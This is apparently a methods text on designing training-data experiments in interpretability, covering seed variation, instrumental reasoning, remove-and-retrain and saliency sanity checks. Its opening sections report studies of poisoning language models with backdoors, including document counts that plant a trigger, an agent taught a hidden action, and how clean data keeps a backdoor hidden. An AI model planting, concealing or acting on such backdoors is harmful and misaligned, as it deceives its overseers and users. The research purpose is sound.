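The shape of a dose-response curve can depend on the unit of dose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught language models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more ordinary text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to teach the behavior and 100 were not, even though 250 documents were a smaller share of the larger models' training data.

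The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The curves for different model sizes nearly coincide when plotted against the number of documents, but are about 22-fold apart when plotted against the documents' share of the text. In the smallest model, 100 documents, about 0.0014% of the text, failed to poison the model, although a share almost nine times smaller succeeded in the largest. A researcher who held the share constant across sizes would plant more documents in the larger models' training text and wrongly conclude that larger models are much easier to poison.

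In fine-tuning, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But the model needed more planted examples to learn the behavior when each training step contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the number of steps that include planted examples, rather than the total number of examples.

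*SilentCall* (2026) reports a fuller test, with 161 fine-tuning runs that varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately. The planted behaviour was a hidden action by an AI agent. No run acquired it with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, whether a run acquired the behaviour depended on the random seed, and runs that acquired it did so at full strength. Averaging across seeds would therefore be misleading, because two full successes and two failures would look like four models with the behaviour at half strength.

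The number of planted examples determined whether the behaviour appeared at all. The clean examples still mattered because they kept the behaviour tied to its trigger, so their balance with the planted examples affected whether it stayed hidden when the trigger was absent.

The number of planted documents needed also varies with the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 and 50,000 planted documents had almost no effect on a more complex agent behaviour. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training text, the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on about 20% of tasks. The experiment used one seed per dose.

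It isn't clear why the number of planted examples needed for simple behaviours stays nearly constant. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a small model in which the trigger strength needed for success grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$, where $\pi$ is the planted share, if the model can learn a feature for the trigger, and as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if it can't. If the share is 20 times smaller, the trigger must be about 2.1 times as strong with feature learning and 4.5 times as strong without it. Feature learning is therefore only a partial explanation, because it weakens the dependence on share but doesn't remove it.

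In OpenAI's experiment, the count and share of incorrect examples changed together because the total stayed at 6,000. A dose of 25% meant 1,500 incorrect examples and 4,500 correct ones. Share may matter more for misalignment than for a trigger, because correct examples counteract misalignment. In the same study, about 120 correct coding examples almost completely realigned a misaligned model. Keeping the 1,500 incorrect examples and tripling the correct ones would separate the effects of count and share.

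### Designing a dose-response experiment

Suppose a researcher claims that repeated word pairs in training text cause induction heads to form, and that these heads let the model copy. With artificial text, the researcher can vary the share of passages that contain repeated pairs from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. These six doses are enough to reveal a threshold and locate it within one step.

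If the true relationship is a straight line, spreading 36 runs evenly over six equally spaced doses makes the standard error of the slope about 46% larger than running half at 0% and half at 100%. Intermediate doses are worth this loss of precision only if the shape of the curve matters to the claim.

The number of seeds depends on how much runs vary. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two doses with 80% probability, when runs at the same dose have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the usual approximation is

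$$n \approx 2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds per dose. If prefix-matching scores vary by 0.05 and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.10, $n$ is 3.9. The approximation is too optimistic for such small samples, so six seeds would be safer.

All-or-nothing outcomes need more seeds per dose. If all four seeds at a dose succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 47% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). Ten successes out of ten would raise that limit to 74%.

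Before training, the researcher should write down the shape of the curve each explanation predicts, along with the measures and cutoffs. Otherwise almost any curve can seem to support the claim, since the researcher could read a flat stretch as a threshold and a decline as a reversal. The main alternatives differ as follows.

| Explanation | Induction heads as dose rises | Copying as dose rises | Copying as dose rises, with heads suppressed |
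|---|---|---|---|
| The heads carry the effect | Increase | Increases over the same doses | Stays low |
| The heads form, but copying uses another route | Increase | Increases | Increases as before |
| The heads form regardless of repetition | Already present at zero | Increases | Depends on whether copying uses the heads |

The last column requires extra runs in which the researcher suppresses the heads during training. A matched control replaces the same amount of text without changing how much of it is repetitive. Another set of runs keeps the number of repetitive passages the same but doubles the total amount of text, to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of the text.

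| Set of runs | Doses | Seeds per dose | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main curve | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Heads suppressed, at 0%, 60% and 100% | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Matched control for the 60% and 100% edits | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Same counts as at 60% and 100%, twice the text | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | | | 78 |

If the main curve shows a threshold between two doses, three more doses in that gap with ten seeds each would add 30 runs.

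This takes little compute with small models. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, the scale that Aoyama and colleagues used, takes about $3\times10^{17}$ operations. All 78 runs take about $2.7\times10^{19}$, counting the 12 longer ones twice. Training one of the 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning study took about 750 times as much compute as all 78 runs together.

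## Confounds of training edits and the controls for them

A training edit rarely changes only one structure. Deleting repetitive text weakens induction heads, but it also removes program code, markup and database records, so the model learns less about these too. If in-context learning then gets worse, the weaker heads are only one possible cause. Economists and medical statisticians have a similar problem when they study a cause they can't set directly. They look for an instrument, which is an outside influence that shifts the suspected cause, and work out what they must assume to attribute the result to that cause.

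### The edit as an instrument

Let $Z$ be 1 for an edited training run and 0 for an unedited one. Let $M$ measure the internal structure and $Y$ the behaviour, with

$$M = cZ + V, \qquad Y = aZ + bM + U.$$

The researcher wants to know $b$, the effect of the structure on the behaviour. The edit changes the structure by $c$ and also affects the behaviour by $a$ through routes that bypass the structure. $U$ and $V$ cover everything else that varies between runs, such as the seed.

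A correlation across ordinary runs would not give $b$. Some runs go better than others for reasons unrelated to the heads, and these runs may have both stronger heads and better in-context learning. $M$ and $Y$ would then rise together even if $b$ were zero. But the researcher decides which runs to edit, so $U$ and $V$ have the same averages in both groups and drop out of the comparison. As in the dose-response model, the edit's total effect on $Y$ is $a + bc$. Dividing this by $c$, its effect on $M$, gives

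$$\frac{a + bc}{c} = b + \frac{a}{c}.$$

The ratio equals $b$ only if $a = 0$, which means the edit affects the behaviour only through the structure. Statisticians call this condition the exclusion restriction. More seeds make the ratio more precise but do not remove the error $a/c$, because every edited run has the same side effect.

In an invented example, an edit raises a head's score by 0.05 and a behaviour score by 0.10, a ratio of 2. If 0.06 of the rise in behaviour came by another route, the true ratio is $(0.10 - 0.06)/0.05 = 0.8$, so the measured ratio is too high by 1.2. If the edit had raised the head's score by only 0.01, the same 0.06 would have made the ratio too high by 6. The ratio is therefore most misleading for edits that barely change the structure.

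A second edit can help expose a side effect. Suppose a different edit raises the head's score by 0.05 and the behaviour by 0.04, a ratio of 0.8. If the head's effect is linear and both edits satisfy the exclusion restriction, the two ratios should agree. Here they differ, so if the effect is linear, at least one edit must have a side effect. Agreement would be weaker evidence that neither edit has a side effect, because both might have the same one. Deleting and duplicating the same text would therefore be a poor pair of edits to compare.

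### Induction heads and in-context learning

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning has this form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, $Z$ is the deletion or duplication of selected text, $M$ is one head's prefix-matching score, and $Y$ is the in-context learning score. The paper acknowledges that there may be hidden confounders, which would make $a$ nonzero.

Random deletion had little effect, which shows that the choice of text matters. It does not show that the text acts through the heads, so the random edits do not test the exclusion restriction.

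A narrower problem is that the selected text strengthens several induction heads, while $M$ covers only one. Suppose three heads each gain 0.05 and together raise the behaviour by 0.10. Dividing 0.10 by one head's gain gives 2, but dividing it by the total gain of 0.15 gives 0.67. Summing the scores of all induction heads would correct this error but would not remove side effects through the rest of the network. Chen, Luo and Pan describe their method as a first-order approximation, not a complete mediation analysis.

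### Variation between seeds

Two runs of the same training procedure can differ by more than the effect of an edit. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and data order. They measured gender bias as the correlation between real employment figures and how each model associated 60 occupations with gendered pronouns. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

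They then trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The correlations now ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared an unedited model at 0.1 with an edited one at 0.4 would have concluded that the swap increased bias.

Because each edited model came from one of the unedited models, Sellam and colleagues could compare them in pairs. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). If runs vary by $\sigma$ in both groups and the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

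$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, pairing gives the same precision with a fifth as many seeds. Training from scratch with and without an edit also allows pairing by seed, but the correlation may be much lower because the runs have longer to diverge.

Training with many seeds does not make up for a small test set. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text, and their average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that saw it only at the end. Resampling both the seeds and the 60 occupations with replacement gave p = 0.132 for the difference. Resampling only the seeds would have given p = 0.005, but that wrongly treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest.

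Similar average scores can also hide differences in behaviour. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but individual answers were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

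where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement settled at about 0.5. If four answers were equally popular, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models agreed on only 62.5% of questions. An edit that changes a third of a model's answers may therefore have changed no more than a new seed would.

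Occasional bad runs are another confound. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten 410-million-parameter models had sudden spikes in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They found no such outliers at the smaller sizes. If a fifth of runs go wrong, a comparison of one edited run with one unedited run will include at least one bad run 36% of the time. Researchers have to fix a rule for excluding bad runs in advance and apply it to both groups. But the edit itself may make training unstable, so they should also report results with and without the exclusions.

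### Finding the same component in another model

The third head in a layer of one model may not correspond to the third head in the same layer of another. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so training with a different seed can put the same function in a different position. An edited run with the same seed starts from the same weights as the original run, which makes a match more likely but does not guarantee one.

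Biderman and colleagues cite research in which broad mechanisms stayed consistent across checkpoints and model sizes, but the neurons involved changed considerably. They also cite work in which the layers containing the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses varied with the seed. If a claim is about a specific neuron or head, the edited model may therefore have no corresponding component on which to test it.

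A functional test avoids part of this problem. For induction heads, the researcher can compute the prefix-matching score of every head in both models. Suppose two heads score 0.50 and 0.20 in the unedited model, and 0.24 and 0.46 in the edited one. A researcher who tracked only the first head would see its score fall by 0.26, as much as the largest fall in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, even though the two heads' scores still total 0.70.

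Comparing the best head in each model can also bias the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The overestimate tends to be larger in a model with many mediocre heads than in one with a single strong head. Choosing the heads on one set of random sequences and scoring them on another removes this bias.

Features from sparse autoencoders are harder to match. Biderman and colleagues point out that autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features. If a feature is missing after an edit, the autoencoder trained on the edited model may have failed to find it. Training several autoencoders on the unedited model would show how often the feature goes missing without an edit.

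### Substitute routes

When a behaviour survives a training edit, the structure behind it may also have survived in a form that the measure doesn't detect. Leavitt and Morcos searched for selectivity hidden in combinations of neurons. They also checked their penalty with a second selectivity index, which was not differentiable and so could not have been part of the loss. Agreement between the two indices made it less likely that the networks had merely learned to score well on the first.

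If the structure has gone, the behaviour may depend on a substitute that was already present in the unedited model or on one that formed only because of the edit. To tell which, the researcher can find the substitute in the edited model and look for a matching component in the unedited one. If there is one, ablating both it and the original structure in the unedited model should do more damage than ablating either alone. If there is none, the edit changed what the network learned, and the edited model is poor evidence about how the original works.

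A function can have several implementations. Chen, Luo and Pan cite research that found structurally different circuits for one mechanism, and they question whether a mechanism should be identified with particular attention heads. A claim about learning should therefore specify whether the model needs those specific heads, any induction head, or any way of copying from context.

### Unequal amounts of training

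The edited BERT models had 50,000 more training steps than the original models they were compared with. This 2.5% increase probably does not explain such a large fall in bias, but continuing the original models for 50,000 steps on unswapped text would have tested whether it did. The models trained from scratch on swapped text had the usual number of steps, but they predicted 20 hidden words per sequence instead of 80, so they too differed from the originals in more than the pronouns.

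Replacing deleted text with other text of the same length keeps the amount of training equal, but the model may learn something from the replacement. Running the experiment with two different replacements would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

Comparing models at equal loss instead of equal training can hide a real effect. If an edit prevents induction heads from forming, the loss rises partly because the heads are missing. Training the edited model until its loss matches the unedited model's would give it time to form the heads or learn a substitute. It is better to compare the models after equal training and to measure the loss separately on tokens that repeat nothing earlier in the context. Induction heads should help little on those tokens, so a difference in loss there would suggest that the edit did more general harm.

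### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples takes much less compute than training from scratch, but it can leave an unusually obvious mark. Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that comparing activations before and after such training reveals clear traces of it.

Researchers could mistake such a trace for the structure they planted. Suppose they fine-tune a model on risky financial advice and find a direction that separates its activations from the original model's. The direction might represent recklessness, finance, or the length or format of the answers. Fine-tuning another copy of the original model on sound financial advice of the same length and format would help separate these possibilities. Only the part of the difference absent from the second copy could be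 specific to risky advice.

The traces that narrow training leaves in a model also make it harder to judge interpretability methods. A method that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting traces of the concentrated training set, and might miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it from examples scattered through ordinary text. Mixing the planted examples into a large amount of ordinary text would make the test more realistic.

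### Remove and retrain

A method for testing the saliency maps of image classifiers shows both the value and the limits of retraining. If a test blanks out the highlighted pixels and measures the drop in accuracy without retraining the classifier, accuracy may fall only because the classifier was not trained on images with missing pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore added retraining.

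1. Train a classifier and use the saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from random weights on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with removing the same share of pixels at random, or with removing those that a simple edge detector ranks highest.

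Their ResNet-50 classifier had 76.68% accuracy on intact ImageNet images. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images with 90% of their pixels removed averaged 63.53% over five runs. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the lost information.

A test on artificial data, with 4 informative features out of 16, showed the same problem. Hooker and colleagues removed the uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after they had removed all the uninformative features, which made up 75% of the total.

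On real images, three common saliency methods did no better than random removal, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy maps, did far better than random removal.

The main objection is that the new classifier is not the one the saliency map describes. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value, and the original network computes $y = x_1$. A correct map highlights only $x_1$. If a researcher removes $x_1$ and trains a new network, it can learn $y = x_2$ and be just as accurate, so the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been unimportant or redundant.

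Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with a film review that contains both "great" and "liked". If a researcher masks "great", a new model can still recognise the review as positive from "liked". They therefore mask the top 10% of words, retrain, rerank the remaining words with the new model, and repeat. On one medical dataset, only this recursive version showed that a simple gradient method picked out important words better than chance. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method of ranking words was consistently best.

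Ranking the words again helps to find redundant cues, but by the fifth round the ranking describes a model trained without the words that the first model used. The result is better evidence about whether the method can find useful words in general than about whether its first explanation was correct.

The holes themselves can also reveal the class. If a saliency method highlights a whole bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped blank that a retrained network can learn to recognise, so a good map would score badly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also discusses it. The 2022 paper's alternative fills in the missing pixels to avoid this leakage and takes 99% less computing time. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the accuracy a retrained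 network can reach depends on how much information about the class the altered images contain, including any that the alteration added.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes remove-and-retrain as one of the more defensible tests, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. The test is best suited to claims about what the data contain. To support a claim about what the original network uses, a researcher also needs to test that network.

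### Untrained networks and random labels

Some apparent discoveries about a trained network would also appear in a network that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this problem in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned about the true classes should look different for them than for a network trained on the true labels.

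Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

Two other methods gave a mixed result. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, gives pixel $i$ the score

$$e_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

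where $S$ is the network's score for a class. A black background has $x_i = 0$, so its score is always zero, and a white digit stands out whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores changed completely when the researchers randomised the weights, but the outline of the digit or bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

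Later work suggests that some of these failures can be fixed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a change to the gradient-times-input method that removed the outline of a digit when the network had trained on random labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights. But it also raises the possibility that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could pass the test by changing with the noise, even if it was never a good explanation.

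Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared trained transformers with random ones in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). As Biderman and colleagues summarise the result, autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of an untrained model. One likely reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. If a layer computes $h = Wx$, and $W$ has $n$ rows of independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, then on average

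$$\lVert Wx - Wx'\rVert^2 = \lVert x - x'\rVert^2.$$

Inputs that form separate groups before a layer tend to form separate groups after it, so an autoencoder can find those groups even when the network has learned nothing.

The result can be read as a criticism of autoencoders or of the automatic scores. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title emphasizes the scores. Trained and untrained models may still have different features, since two sets of features can be equally easy to describe but differ in what they represent or how the model uses them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends this work by comparing autoencoders with random baselines.

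An untrained network is a useful control for claims that a particular text produced a feature. If the feature still appears after that text is deleted from the training data, the network may have learned it from other text, or the feature may come straight from the input. If the feature also appears in an untrained network, training on other text is not needed to explain why it survived the deletion.

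### Choosing the control runs

Different control runs rule out different explanations. The table uses the example of an edit that deletes repetitive passages to weaken induction heads.

| Run | Training text | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, several seeds | Original text | The difference is ordinary variation between runs |
| Random edit | Equally many random passages deleted | Any loss of text has this effect |
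| Matched edit | Passages deleted on the same subjects, with little repetition | The model lost knowledge of those subjects |
| Altered add-back | Deleted passages restored, with the repetition broken up | The model needed something else in those passages |
| Full add-back | Deleted passages restored later in training | The edit did lasting damage |

Chen, Luo and Pan used random edits as controls in their Pythia experiments, and Rosser and Lee did the same when they deleted fine-tuning examples for OLMo 3. Adding the deleted text back with its repetition broken up is a better test of the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the deletion affects in-context learning only through the induction heads. If in-context learning recovers while the induction heads remain weak, the deleted text must have helped in some other way. If neither recovers, the repetition probably mattered, though breaking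 it up may also have made the text less natural.

The full add-back needs its own control, because any further training may improve the model. The researcher should continue training another copy of the edited model on the same amount of random text. If restoring the passages strengthens the heads without improving in-context learning, either the heads are not enough to improve it or they formed too late to help.

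Scoring should be blind wherever it requires judgement. A colleague can remove the run names, shuffle the maps or feature descriptions, and include some from untrained networks. Showing some items twice would reveal how consistent each scorer is. The researcher should also remove any plots that could identify a run, such as the value curves in CoinRun.

### Crossing the edit with ablation

Ablating the structure in both the edited and the unedited model combines a test of use with a test of learning. The design has four cells, written $Y_{za}$, where $Y$ is the behaviour, $z$ is 1 after the edit and $a$ is 1 after ablation. The table shows the copying accuracy that six hypotheses predict when the edit is meant to prevent induction heads from forming. The numbers are invented, and guessing would score close to 0%.

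| Hypothesis | Unedited, intact ($Y_{00}$) | Unedited, ablated ($Y_{01}$) | Edited, intact ($Y_{10}$) | Edited, ablated ($Y_{11}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit removes the heads, and copying depends on them | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The edit removes the heads, but the model learns a substitute | 80% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Copying never depends on the heads, and the edit harms it by another route | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
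| The model needs the heads to learn to copy, but not afterwards | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| The heads survive, and the edit harms copying by another route | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| The edit removes the heads and also harms copying by another route | 80% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The usual summary of such a table is the interaction,

$$I = (Y_{00} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{11}),$$

which measures how much less the ablation matters after the edit. It is 50 points in both of the first two rows, although copying fails in one edited model and survives in the other. The researcher therefore has to look at all four cells.

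Comparing the ablated unedited model with the intact edited model gives some evidence about the edit's side effects. If the edit only removes the heads, the edited model learns no substitute for them, and the unedited model doesn't compensate for the ablation (self-repair), the two should score the same, as in the first row. In the last row, the edited model scores 20 points lower, which suggests that the edit also lowers the score in some way other than removing the heads. Self-repair can exaggerate this difference by raising the ablated model's score, and a learned substitute can hide it by raising the edited model's score.

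The design cannot separate the third and fourth hypotheses, which predict the same result in every cell. To separate them, the researcher could keep the original text and use a penalty to suppress the heads only while the model is learning to copy. If the heads are needed for learning, copying should fail. The penalty would also need a matched control, since it could disrupt training in other ways.

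Scores near the limits of a test can also mislead. If guessing scored 30% instead of 0%, ablation could not lower the edited model's score in the first row, even if its heads had survived. Logits usually have more room to fall than accuracy does. The researcher should also measure the heads directly and use the same functional test to choose which heads to ablate in each model.

Chen, Luo and Pan came close to this design. They ablated an induction head in their deletion and duplication runs, but measured the effect on copying in artificial sequences rather than on the in-context learning score. Repeating the ablations and measuring that score would show whether the edits changed in-context learning by changing what the heads contribute.

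The additional cells take little extra compute because ablation needs no training. With ten seeds, the basic design requires 20 trained networks, each tested intact and ablated. Adding a matched edit and an ablation of random heads produces nine cells and 90 measurements but requires only 30 trained networks.
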